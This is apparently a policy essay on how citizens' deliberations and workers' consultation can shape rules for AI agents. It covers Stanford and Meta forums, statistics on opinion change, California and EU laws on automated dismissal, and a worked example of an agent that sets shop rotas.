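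In November 2025, Meta and Stanford gave 319 Americans a choice of this kind about AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. The glasses could decide what to record without asking, decide but ask permission first, or record only when the wearer told them to. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) could then report the level of support for each degree of autonomy, which a company or regulator can act on.

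People who agree to spend days discussing AI differ from people who ignore the invitation. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, measured this when it held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 177 were willing and free to attend for four days, and 40 took part. Graduates made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, while people on the political right made up 11% of respondents and 7% of volunteers.

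The organisers corrected for this by giving some volunteers a better chance in the draw, which brought graduates down to 37.5% of the assembly. Only three members placed themselves on the political right. The organisers balanced the group by traits such as age, sex, education and politics, but not by views on AI, although the questionnaire had asked about them. A deliberation on agents should probably balance for those views too, because a group with few sceptics will hear few of their arguments.

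Meeting online is cheaper, and it suits carers and people who cannot travel. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe the video platform they built for Stanford's polls and warn that other people lack a good connection, confidence with the technology or a quiet room. They suggest stipends and training. For rules on agents, including these people is worth paying for, because an agent may decide on the benefit claim of someone who has no broadband and will never use Muse.

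### The briefing and the discussions

For the glasses forum, an advisory committee vetted a briefing that set out arguments for and against each proposal. Participants could also question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing, and 56.5% of them did.

The briefing has a lot of influence in these polls because Stanford's guidelines tell moderators not to add outside information or correct false statements. The online platform follows the same policy and displays only arguments that the organisers have vetted. If a briefing on approval requests left out the evidence that people approve dangerous commands, participants would hear about it only if an expert or another participant raised it. As a precaution, organisers could let a company that sells agents and a group that opposes them each choose some of the evidence, and publish the briefing before the event so that others can object.

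Participants then meet by video in groups of about 8 to 15, without a human moderator. The software runs a queue of speakers, limits how long each person talks and lets the group vote to move on. Each group also writes questions for a panel of experts. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by ordinary video call with a moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats.

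Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, are warier of automation. They argue that deliberation also teaches people skills such as listening and handling conflict, and that software which decides who speaks and enforces rigid time limits takes over work people should practise. This is a good objection if the aim is to build those skills, but it matters less to a regulator who mainly wants to know what an informed public thinks.

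The software can also fail without anyone noticing. Stanford's platform normally prompts quiet participants to speak, but Gelauff and colleagues disclose that from February 2025 to February 2026 it logged these prompts as shown without showing them. The glasses forum took place in that period, yet the June 2026 report on it still says that the platform "nudged participants to speak". Nobody can tell whether the results would have changed if the quieter participants had been prompted. An observer in a few of the groups with a checklist of what the software should do might have caught the fault on the first day.

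### Measuring change in the Colorado poll

In the autumn of 2025, Stanford held a poll on Colorado's AI law, which covered software that makes or shapes important decisions about people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* dates the poll to October and reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in work, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of developers and deployers. Gelauff and colleagues list the poll under September with 186 people, and neither source explains the difference.

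A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate of public opinion. If *p* is the share of the sample that supports a proposal and *n* is the number of people in it, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, at about 7 percentage points either way for 202 people and 14 for 52. If 60% of the 52 Coloradans wanted a right to human review, the true share in the state could be from about 47% to 73%, so a legislator could not be sure that a majority wanted it. The formula also assumes a random sample, and real samples are never quite random.

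It is the wrong formula for a change of opinion, because the same people answer both surveys. Most of them keep their view, so the accidents of who is in the sample largely cancel out. The uncertainty comes from the people who switch. If *a* people move to support and *b* people move away from it, the margin on the change is:

1.96 × √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose support among the 202 rises from 101 people to 117, an increase of 7.9 percentage points. If 24 people switched to support and 8 switched away from it, the margin of error is 5.4 points, so the rise is probably real. If 60 switched to support and 44 switched away, the margin is 9.8 points and the rise could be chance. The published percentages would be the same in both cases, so organisers should publish the number of people who switched in each direction, or at least the result of a test that accounts for these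 switches.

Even a real change may have nothing to do with the deliberation. People might have read about a scandal between the two surveys, or thought harder about the subject because of the first one. Suppose that among the 273 controls, 20 people joined and 12 left, a rise of 2.9 points. The deliberation then accounts for only about 5 of the 7.9 points. The margin of error on that difference, which includes the uncertainty in both groups, is 6.7 points, so the deliberation may have had no effect.

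Some deliberation events have no control group, so their results can't be compared with what would have happened without deliberation. This was true of one of the three Stanford polls analysed in *Beyond Polarization* (2026). Even with a control group, the comparison can be biased, because people who volunteer to spend a weekend debating may be readier to change their minds than people who only fill in surveys. In a Norwegian study that Gelauff and colleagues describe, two groups deliberated on different topics, so each could serve as the control for the other.

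Before the poll, Colorado's legislators had postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The poll therefore concerned a law that was open to change, which is not true of most such exercises. But Stanford's description of the poll mentions no legislator or agency that had agreed to respond to the results, so it is impossible to say whether the participants' views had any influence.

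### When "don't know" disappears

Support for a proposal can also rise because people who had no opinion form one. This happened in the glasses forum.

| Proposal for AI glasses | Support before | Support after | "Don't know" or no answer, before | "Don't know" or no answer, after | Average rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They decide what to record without the wearer | 18.2% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 3.9% | 3.1 to 2.4 |
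| They decide what to record but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 14.9% | 4.4% | 5.6 to 5.6 |
| They record only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% | 7.9 to 8.6 |

Support for glasses that ask permission rose by almost 5 points, but the average rating hardly moved. Among people who gave an opinion, support was 48.5% before deliberation and 48.1% after. A company could truthfully announce that deliberation had raised support for the design, even though it had not done so among people with an opinion. Support for the wearer's control rose from about 81% to 87% of those with an opinion, and its average rating rose too.

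The report tests changes in support for more than 20 proposals. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance alone. The rise in support for letting companies decide how people use the glasses at work or school (p = 0.012) might be such a result. The shift towards the wearer's control is much safer to rely on.

Publishing full tables lets outsiders do this kind of checking. For example, according to the report, the share of Americans who thought AI had positive effects on their lives fell by 9.7 points between the 2023 and 2025 forums. But its table shows a fall from 54.4% to 47.2%, which is 7.2 points. A reader with the table can catch this error, which someone with only a press release would have repeated.

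### What the forums on agents found

The largest deliberative poll on agents so far in the United States and India is the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, which Stanford held with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the forum's 503 participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as needing approval before finalising an action.

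They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture, but to ask about it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries preferred giving this information themselves to having the agent infer it from their language or location, which is useful for anyone regulating how agents guess users' preferences. They also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

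The finding about approval is harder to use, because neither summary gives ratings before and after the discussions. "More open" could mean that support for an agent handling investments rose from 20% to 35% when approval was compulsory, or from 45% to 70%, and only the second would be a majority. People also accepted riskier uses only on certain conditions, which is different from changing their minds about those uses during the forum. Before citing public support, a drafter needs the ratings for each proposal in each country. If each country had about 250 participants, the margin of error on each national figure would be about 6 points.

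Gelauff and colleagues list two sessions of small-group discussion totalling two and a half hours. Their attendance figures imply that participants spent an average of about an hour and 40 minutes in discussion, not counting time spent reading and listening to experts. That is enough time to weigh a few clear options, but probably not to work out how an approval rule should treat a recurring payment.

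After deliberating, 85.5% of participants in the glasses forum wanted the wearer to start every recording, and only 46.0% supported glasses that chose the moment and then asked. People may therefore accept an agent that asks for approval without thinking it the best arrangement. The comparison with payments is loose because recording also intrudes on bystanders, whereas a mistaken payment mostly hurts the person who pays. But the result is a good reason to offer participants more options than an agent that asks for approval and one that doesn't.

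Stanford and Meta had already held public deliberations on AI agents in October 2024, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants and 1,033 people in control groups. Participants discussed how far agents should act unprompted, and the trade-offs over consent, transparency and human-like behaviour. Stanford recruited each country's sample separately and treats the event as five independent deliberations, so the combined total does not make any country's results more precise. With about 180 participants per country, each national figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

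People in all five countries were more positive about AI's effect on their lives after the discussions. The share who thought it positive rose from 77.2% to 88.7% in Nigeria and from 71.3% to 83.1% in India, but only from 62.7% to 63.8% in South Africa. It also rose in the four countries of the 2023 forum, which was about chatbots, and among the Americans in the glasses forum. People may fear AI less once they understand it, and fewer "don't know" answers could account for part of the rise, so the results don't show that anyone slanted the discussions. But the companies that pay for such events have an interest in this result, and the share rose in all ten groups, which is a reason to have critics of the industry check the briefing.

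Stanford published the glasses results in 2026 and planned a second industry-wide forum for later that year. Siu said the forum would have more companies and a wider scope.

### What sponsors leave off the agenda

The two guiding questions Meta lists for the 2025 forum are how people should use agents and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" The 2024 forum asked how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". All three questions are based on the assumption that people will use agents and want to. None is about whether some decisions should never be made by agents, or whether a provider should pay when its agent breaks a user's instructions. The same laboratory used the same method in the Colorado poll and did ask about developers' and deployers' legal responsibilities.

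A company is entitled to ask the public only about its own products, and PayPal would have little reason to hold a forum on bail. But regulators should not treat the results as the public's view of how to govern agents when participants had little chance to give one. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* notes that OpenAI and Meta have both described their deliberative projects as a complement to regulation. If so, governments are left to ask the public the remaining questions.

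Outside vetting helps with only part of this problem. For the 2025 forum, academics and nonprofits, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also sat on the expert panels. They could ensure that participants heard both sides of a proposal, but even a perfectly balanced account of whether an agent should infer a user's culture would not inform participants about other issues, such as refunds.

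A sponsor's interest can also affect what counts as a problem. For its invitation-only symposium in July 2026, *Understanding AI Adoption*, the lab asked for papers on the "challenges and obstacles" people face in adopting AI. A person's refusal to give an agent their bank login is an obstacle to adoption, but it may also be a sensible choice, and a forum on agents should be able to report it as one.

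Some people would give companies a bigger role. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global consultation through services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because nothing else could reach enough people fast enough. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. But those companies would be hosting a consultation about their own conduct, and the consultation would miss people who avoid AI, whose objections are among those a regulator most needs to hear.

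Universities and governments have interests too. An EPFL professor who helped to organise the Swiss assembly also gave its opening presentation, and one of the final proposals calls for lasting funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. The proposal may well have been the members' own idea. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities had been the most trusted institutions in the survey beforehand. An opening talk by someone from outside EPFL would easily have removed the doubt about whether the presentation influenced the proposal.

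The simplest way to keep sponsors from controlling the agenda is to give someone without a stake the final say over it, and to reserve some time for questions that participants add themselves. Sponsors could pay into a fund that the organisers control, under a published contract that gives no sponsor a veto over the questions or the report.

### From proposals to law in Switzerland and Paris

The Swiss assembly lasted four days, far longer than the Stanford forums. On the first weekend, its members learned about AI, heard from researchers and two members of parliament, and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second weekend, they narrowed these to five issues, agreed on objectives for each, and drafted proposals. They edited the wording together on a large screen and settled disagreements by vote.

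The members ended with 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI systems against ethical criteria, and a label to certify that a person had made something. Their clearest statement about agents is in the report's preamble, not in the proposals. In the preamble, which the organisers compiled from closing remarks, the members did not want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on its power to decide autonomously. No proposal specifies which decisions the limits should cover or what the limits should be, so a legislator who agrees with the members would still have to write the whole rule.

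The members liked the process and gave the final report an average of 10.4 out of 11. They were also more favourable to AI by the end. EPFL offers the 20 proposals as a basis for further reflection and plans to publicise them, but its report names nobody who has to answer them, and the Swiss authorities have not promised to act on any of them.

Paris has gone furthest in avoiding this. Its permanent citizens' assembly wrote a bill on homelessness, which the city council adopted in July 2024. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the nonprofit DemocracyNext and has helped design permanent assemblies, describes the process in an essay in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues).

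The assembly's members started with 43 ideas. In three meetings with politicians and city officials, they asked what the city already did, what it could combine and what would not work as written, and reduced the list to 20 measures in legal language. The members approved the bill unanimously before it went to the council's committees and then to a vote. Opposition parties were invited to every plenary session, so the bill did not depend on one party's support, and the city promised to review progress after a year. The council's own regulations had recognised the assembly since 2021, which made it difficult to ignore.

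Joint drafting would suit rules on agents, because a small practical detail can make a good idea unworkable. If an assembly wanted to limit account freezes to six hours, a bank's investigators could explain during drafting that they need until noon to reach some customers, and the members could choose between a longer limit and a larger night shift. In the usual process, an official would reject the proposal months later.

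Officials, who know the law and attend such meetings as part of their job, could talk the members out of ideas that officials find inconvenient. Publishing the 43 ideas next to the 20 measures, with a reason for each idea that was dropped, would let outsiders judge whether this had happened. A city council also has limited powers, so Paris could use this method to decide which benefit claims its own software may refuse, but not to change who pays when a bank's agent makes a mistake.

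### Drafting a rule from one finding

The finding that approval makes people more open to risky uses is the one that a legislator is most likely to want to turn into law. A rule for financial tasks might read:

1. An agent must get its principal's approval before it pays more than $200, borrows or invests money, or cancels an insurance policy.
2. The request must state the recipient, the full cost and any step that nobody can reverse.
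3. If the principal does not answer, the agent must not act, and must warn the principal of anything that will lapse.
4. The principal may approve identical repeat payments once a year, but may not otherwise turn these requests off.
5. The provider must test every year how many wrong requests its users catch, and publish the result.

The forum supports the general idea of clause 1 and very little else.

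| Clause | Choice the drafter made | What the finding leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A $200 threshold and a list of acts | Where "high-stakes" begins, and whether borrowing $50 belongs with investing $5,000 |
| 2 | Three facts in every request | What people need to see before their approval means anything |
| 3 | Silence means no | Whether an agent should let a policy expire because its owner is in hospital |
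| 4 | Users may not opt out | Whether people who want approval for themselves would impose it on everyone |
| 5 | Annual tests | Whether approval prevents mistakes, which is a question of fact |

Clause 4 goes furthest beyond the evidence. Someone can be happier to use an agent that asks first and still think their neighbour should be free to use one that doesn't. The drafter may have good reasons to forbid opting out, since so many Claude Code users turned off approval requests, but should give those reasons instead of citing the forum. Approval was only one example of a safeguard that participants accepted, so a spending cap might also satisfy them.

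The finding also gives no guidance on affected people, because participants were considering agents that would act for them.

Some of these gaps could go back to the public as questions people can answer. Suppose a typical household makes 12 payments a month above $50, four above $200 and one above $1,000. Requiring approval above each of these thresholds would mean 144, 48 or 12 requests a year, respectively. At $1,000, the household would hardly notice the rule, but an agent could send $900 to the wrong company without asking. To help the drafter choose and defend a threshold, a second poll could offer these three choices, along with test results on how carefully people read the twelfth request of the month.

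### Signs of an empty exercise

A rule-maker who receives an invitation to sponsor or attend a deliberation can usually find out in advance whether it is likely to matter. These are bad signs:

- No decision is pending. The organisers cannot name the rule or product that might change, or the date by which somebody will decide.
- Nobody has a duty to reply. The report will go to "stakeholders", none of whom has promised to read it.
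- The briefing is one-sided. Its authors all work for companies that sell agents, or all campaign against them, and nobody else has checked it.
- Every option suits the sponsor. Participants may choose how an agent introduces itself but not whether it may handle the task.
- The organisers will publish only a summary, without the questions, the full results or the control group's answers.

A public deliberation that shows only one of these signs can still be useful, but one that shows several is more likely to produce good publicity than a better rule. The Swiss assembly, for example, had no decision to inform, but a parliament that took up the subject later could still use its members' proposals.

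The duty to reply is the easiest to fix, because a government can take it on alone. Before sending invitations, it can name the minister who will reply, set a deadline, and commit to accepting, changing or rejecting each recommendation with a reason. The reason should be specific enough for participants to challenge. If they preferred a threshold of $50 and the minister chose $200, the minister might explain that in trials people stopped reading the requests after the fifth one each month. Participants could then ask to see the trials.

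## Bringing workers into decisions about AI agents

Workers need a say that continues after any rule on AI agents takes effect. A minister can consult a sample of citizens and reply to them once, but an employer may change its software every few months, and its staff usually know within a week or two whether the change has made their work worse.

AI agents affect workers in two ways that call for different remedies. They can take over tasks and judgement, as when an agent writes the copy that a marketing assistant used to write. They can also make decisions about workers, such as setting their hours, scoring them or closing their accounts. A courier could lose their job this way even if no agent can make the deliveries. Notice, retraining and bargaining help the marketing assistant, while the courier needs an explanation, a way to appeal and a human decision-maker.

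### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, which is small compared with the well over 1.5 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

This count probably misses many job losses, because it includes a cut only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. It leaves out jobs that a company never advertised and posts it did not refill. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026, more than twice the average from the announcements.

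The count may also include jobs that no software has taken over. A company that hired too many people may blame AI because that is more flattering than admitting the mistake. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks job cuts, points out that the money for a role can go to AI whether or not AI does the work. The worker is unemployed either way, but a rule reserving certain tasks for people would not stop a company from cutting staff to pay for data centres.

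Challenger's monthly figures are also a reason for caution. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. The figures probably depend on a few large announcements and on which reason companies prefer to give, since agents' ability to replace people did not fall thirtyfold in five months.

When a company attributes job cuts to AI, that doesn't prove that an agent now does the work, or that the jobs would have survived without one. Comparisons between industries are more useful because they don't rely on companies' explanations. Goldman finds that subsectors with higher AI adoption tend to have weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. It also sees a drag on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs. But these findings don't establish whether AI caused the weakness or struggling firms adopted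 AI to save money.

Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its usual trend since 2022. This estimate and the job-loss figure cover different periods, and the construction figure is not a headcount, so the difference of 111,000 jobs is not a reliable measure of net gain. The construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers have the skills to do them. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's finding that workers aged 35 and over are affected most.

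Forecasts of jobs lost to AI are far larger than any count of them. In June 2026, Goldman raised its estimate of the share of US jobs that generative AI could displace to over 9%, or about 15 million jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). At 11,000 jobs a month, reaching that total would take more than a century, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the pace increasing.

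California is trying to learn more about when AI contributes to layoffs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that policymakers lack reliable information on this. Employers must already give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, meaning 50 or more people laid off within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer that makes such a layoff wholly or in substantial part because of AI must also state how many jobs will be cut, which tasks AI will take over and what type of system will do them. The state will publish quarterly summaries.

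The employer still decides whether AI was a "substantial" cause, and may not want the publicity of saying so. New York added a box for automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and in the first months no employer ticked it. The Californian notice must include more detail, which an inspector can compare with what the company tells its investors. Firms that lay off fewer than 50 people will not have to file one. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal for 90 days' notice and a right for displaced workers to bid first for other jobs with the employer, so the law gives workers information but no say over the layoffs.

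### Workers who keep the job but lose discretion

Far more people will work alongside AI agents than lose their jobs to them, and the issue for them is how much they still decide. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those paired with an agent edited the text themselves 20% less, sent many more messages, mostly to direct the work, and produced 60% more per person. Their work had shifted from writing towards supervising, which some people enjoy and others find duller. A short online experiment can't show how a copywriter would feel about that change after two years.

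The effect of AI software on workers depends a great deal on whether they may ignore it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support staff who received suggested replies while chatting with customers. They were free to ignore the suggestions and followed only about 38% of them, yet their productivity rose by 15% on average. Hotel housekeepers can have much less freedom. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a system that sends them instructions in real time and reorders their tasks as guests check in. Housekeepers who used to choose the order of their rooms, perhaps leaving the heaviest until after a break, now follow the order the system sets.

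Saving time on a task does not necessarily give the worker more freedom. The workplace analytics company ActivTrak found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Busy people may simply be more likely to use AI, so the figure does not prove that AI lengthens the day. Whether an AI agent's suggestions are optional is a design choice that workers can bargain over.

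### Europe's rule on dismissing platform workers

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU's clearest rule on software that makes decisions about workers is in the Platform Work Directive of 2024. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment". That phrase should cover an app that leaves a courier's account open but stops offering the courier any work.

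The rule protects self-employed couriers as well as employees and, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, has no exception for workers who consented. The platform must give written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, a person must answer within two weeks. The staff who oversee the software need the competence and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

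Errors in such systems seem to be common. Human Rights Watch, where Simet and Bacciarelli work, surveyed platform workers in Texas. Almost a third reported that an algorithm had locked them out of their account at some point, and close to half of that group were later cleared. So roughly one in seven of the workers surveyed had been locked out and then cleared. These figures are self-reported and come from a group that campaigns for tighter rules, but even half that rate would be high for a decision that stops someone's income overnight.

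Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). A day earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as compliant. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Germany's upper house had urged the government to present a bill before the deadline, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

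In EU countries that have not yet adopted the directive, a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private company, so in most of the EU it does not yet protect anyone directly. Regulators can still use older law. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, although the Netherlands had not adopted the directive. Such a fine punishes the platform but does little for a driver who needs their account back within days.

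### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

California took two attempts to pass a similar rule. Senator Jerry McNerney's first bill, SB 7, passed both chambers in 2025. It covered hiring, promotion, discipline and termination, according to HR Dive, and would have required employers to tell workers before using such software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting to notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and to a ban on relying mainly on customer ratings, which can be used to reward good employees.

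McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026), the new bill dropped the advance notice requirement and added a ban on software that predicts workers' behaviour. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) and the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators then narrowed the bill further.

| Subject | The bill in June 2026 | The law Newsom signed |
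|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| What the reviewer does | Investigates independently | Corroborates the output, and may use the system's own data |
| Predicting behaviour | Banned for any employment decision | Banned only for acting against workers who use their legal rights |
| What the worker can get | A copy of 12 months of their data | A description of their data |

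Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employee must receive a written notice naming a contact.

The unions and privacy groups behind the bill cited a 2025 survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or 12% of all managers surveyed, let it decide alone. The survey came from ResumeBuilder, a commercial site for jobseekers, so these figures are a rough indication at best. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups replied that the bill covered low-risk tools and employers of every size. They also said that any misstep would lead to costly litigation and that the bill would discourage tools that might reduce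 bias.

Litigation is less of a concern now because the final version of the bill leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, while an earlier version let workers sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so a company that unlawfully dismissed 100 people would owe $50,000, though a court could also order damages.

A more serious weakness of the corroboration rule is that the law doesn't say which data the reviewer must look at. The committee's analysis describes delivery vans whose cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who checks a driver's score against the camera's list of incidents will find that they match, because both contain the same mistake. Watching the video might reveal the mistake, but the law doesn't require it. Drafters elsewhere should require at least one source that the system did not produce, and should make the reviewer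 hear the worker first.

The change from "worker" to "employee" probably excludes most Uber and Lyft drivers, whom California treats as contractors. Both companies opposed the bill. The European directive protects the people whose accounts apps most often close, but it does not cover the office and warehouse staff whom California protects.

Newsom also signed several laws that reserve whole jobs for people. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that stops California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees to be human. These laws give the affected workers far more security than a right to corroboration. They also decide on everyone's behalf that a person should do the work, without examining particular tasks. That is easier to defend for teachers than it would be for most occupations.

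### Works councils, union contracts and consultation

Legislators set the minimum requirements in all these laws. Workers can also influence what their own employer does, through channels that differ mainly in whether workers can block a decision.

In Germany, staff can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers most software that logs what people do. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The council may also call in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI.

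The right depends on monitoring, however, so an agent that takes over half of a worker's tasks without recording anything about the worker may not trigger it. Hamburg's labour court ruled in January 2024 that a works council could not stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did. Councils have some rights over job losses, but they can mostly obtain compensation and retraining rather than stop the cuts.

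A union with enough power can also bargain for protection against replacement. In the United States, the journalists' union at Politico won a clause requiring the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would materially change their jobs, and to keep human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. The company then published AI-written summaries of political events in 2024 and launched a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. In November 2025, more than a year after the summaries appeared, an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the agreement.

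A duty to notify staff and consider their comments applies even in workplaces without a strong union. French employers with at least 50 employees must consult their staff committee before introducing new technology. They must wait for the committee's opinion but don't have to follow it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre found that a company had started piloting several AI tools before its committee had given an opinion, and suspended the tools until the consultation was over. Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms will similarly have to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and will have to give workers a private channel to talk to one another.

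| Channel | What triggers it | What workers can block | Documented outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| German works council | Technology that can monitor staff | Its introduction, until the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides | Hamburg, 2024: the council could not block ChatGPT on private accounts |
| Union contract | Whatever the clause names | Whatever the clause forbids | Politico, 2025: an arbitrator found that the company broke its AI clause |
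| Duty to consult | A plan to introduce new technology | Nothing permanently; a court can delay the launch | Nanterre, 2025: the court suspended a pilot |

A veto is the strongest of these, but many workers have no way to use one. About two in five German private-sector employees have a works council, and about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. A law meant to cover all workers will probably need a duty to consult them, with a court able to suspend the software. It can limit vetoes to workplaces that have worker representatives to use them.

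### An employer wants an agent to set shifts

If a shop with 60 employees wanted an agent to write its weekly rota, SB 947 would not apply unless the shop used the results to discipline someone. In Germany, the works council would have a say on two grounds, because it must also agree to when daily work starts and ends.

The shop should speak to its staff before it chooses a product, while dropping the idea is still possible. It should say what problem it wants to solve, since empty tills on Saturdays and a high wage bill call for different rotas. Before anybody agrees to a trial, staff or their representatives need to know:

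- what data the agent uses about each person, and what it may not use;
- what it tries to achieve, and how much weight it gives to cost, fairness and people's preferences;
- which changes it can make without a manager;
- how people can see why they got a shift, and whom they can ask to change it;
- what would make the shop switch the agent off.

The list of forbidden data is important. Simet and Bacciarelli recount that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. An agent that learns from attendance records could easily do the same without anyone asking it to.

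For the next four weeks, the agent drafts rotas while the shop keeps using the manager's. Suppose the drafts would save $900 a week but would cut eight people's hours by more than a fifth, and six of the eight can't work evenings because they have children. The representatives ask for a minimum number of hours per person, which reduces the saving to $700. The shop and its staff can now argue about whether guaranteed hours for everyone are worth $200 a week, a question of value they couldn't have stated as clearly before the trial.

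If they go ahead, they divide the decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Draft the rota from people's availability and expected custom | The agent |
| Offer an open shift to volunteers | The agent |
| Publish the rota | The manager, after checking everyone whose hours fall |
| Move somebody's published shift without their agreement | The manager |
| Refuse leave or a regular day off | The manager |
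| Cut anyone's hours by more than a fifth within three months | The manager, after talking to them |
| Discipline someone for missing a shift | The manager, without a score from the agent |
| Change the agent's aims or data | The employer, after consulting staff again |

A rota for 60 people contains about 300 shifts, too many for a manager to approve one by one. The screen should therefore list only the people who lose hours, and compare their hours with three months earlier as well as the previous week. If the agent cuts a 30-hour week by 5% every fortnight, each cut is an hour and a half or less, but after five cuts the worker has about 23 hours, a loss of more than a fifth. A manager who saw only weekly changes might never notice this loss.

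After three months, the shop and the representatives compare the results, including who resigned, with the trial's predictions. The manager should still write a rota by hand occasionally. Otherwise, in a year or two, nobody in the shop will be able to judge the agent's drafts or do without it.

### Whether consultation slows adoption and costs jobs

Employers object that consultation takes so long that competitors will install the software first and take their customers, and the jobs will be lost anyway. There is some evidence that consultation slows adoption. In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019), Genz, Bellmann and Matthes found less digital technology in German workplaces with a works council than in those without one. But councils seemed to encourage the technology where many employees did physically demanding work. This suggests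 that staff accept tools that reduce physical strain and resist some others, which is roughly what a consultation is meant to find out. The data are from 2016 and cannot show how councils respond to AI agents.

The claim about jobs has less support. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed research on worker representation in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that it has mostly small effects, slightly positive if anything, on companies' performance and on workers' pay and job security. If faster adoption protected jobs, we would also expect stronger hiring in the industries that adopt AI most, and Goldman finds the opposite. That correlation doesn't show what happens over ten years, when a company that refused to modernise might have closed.

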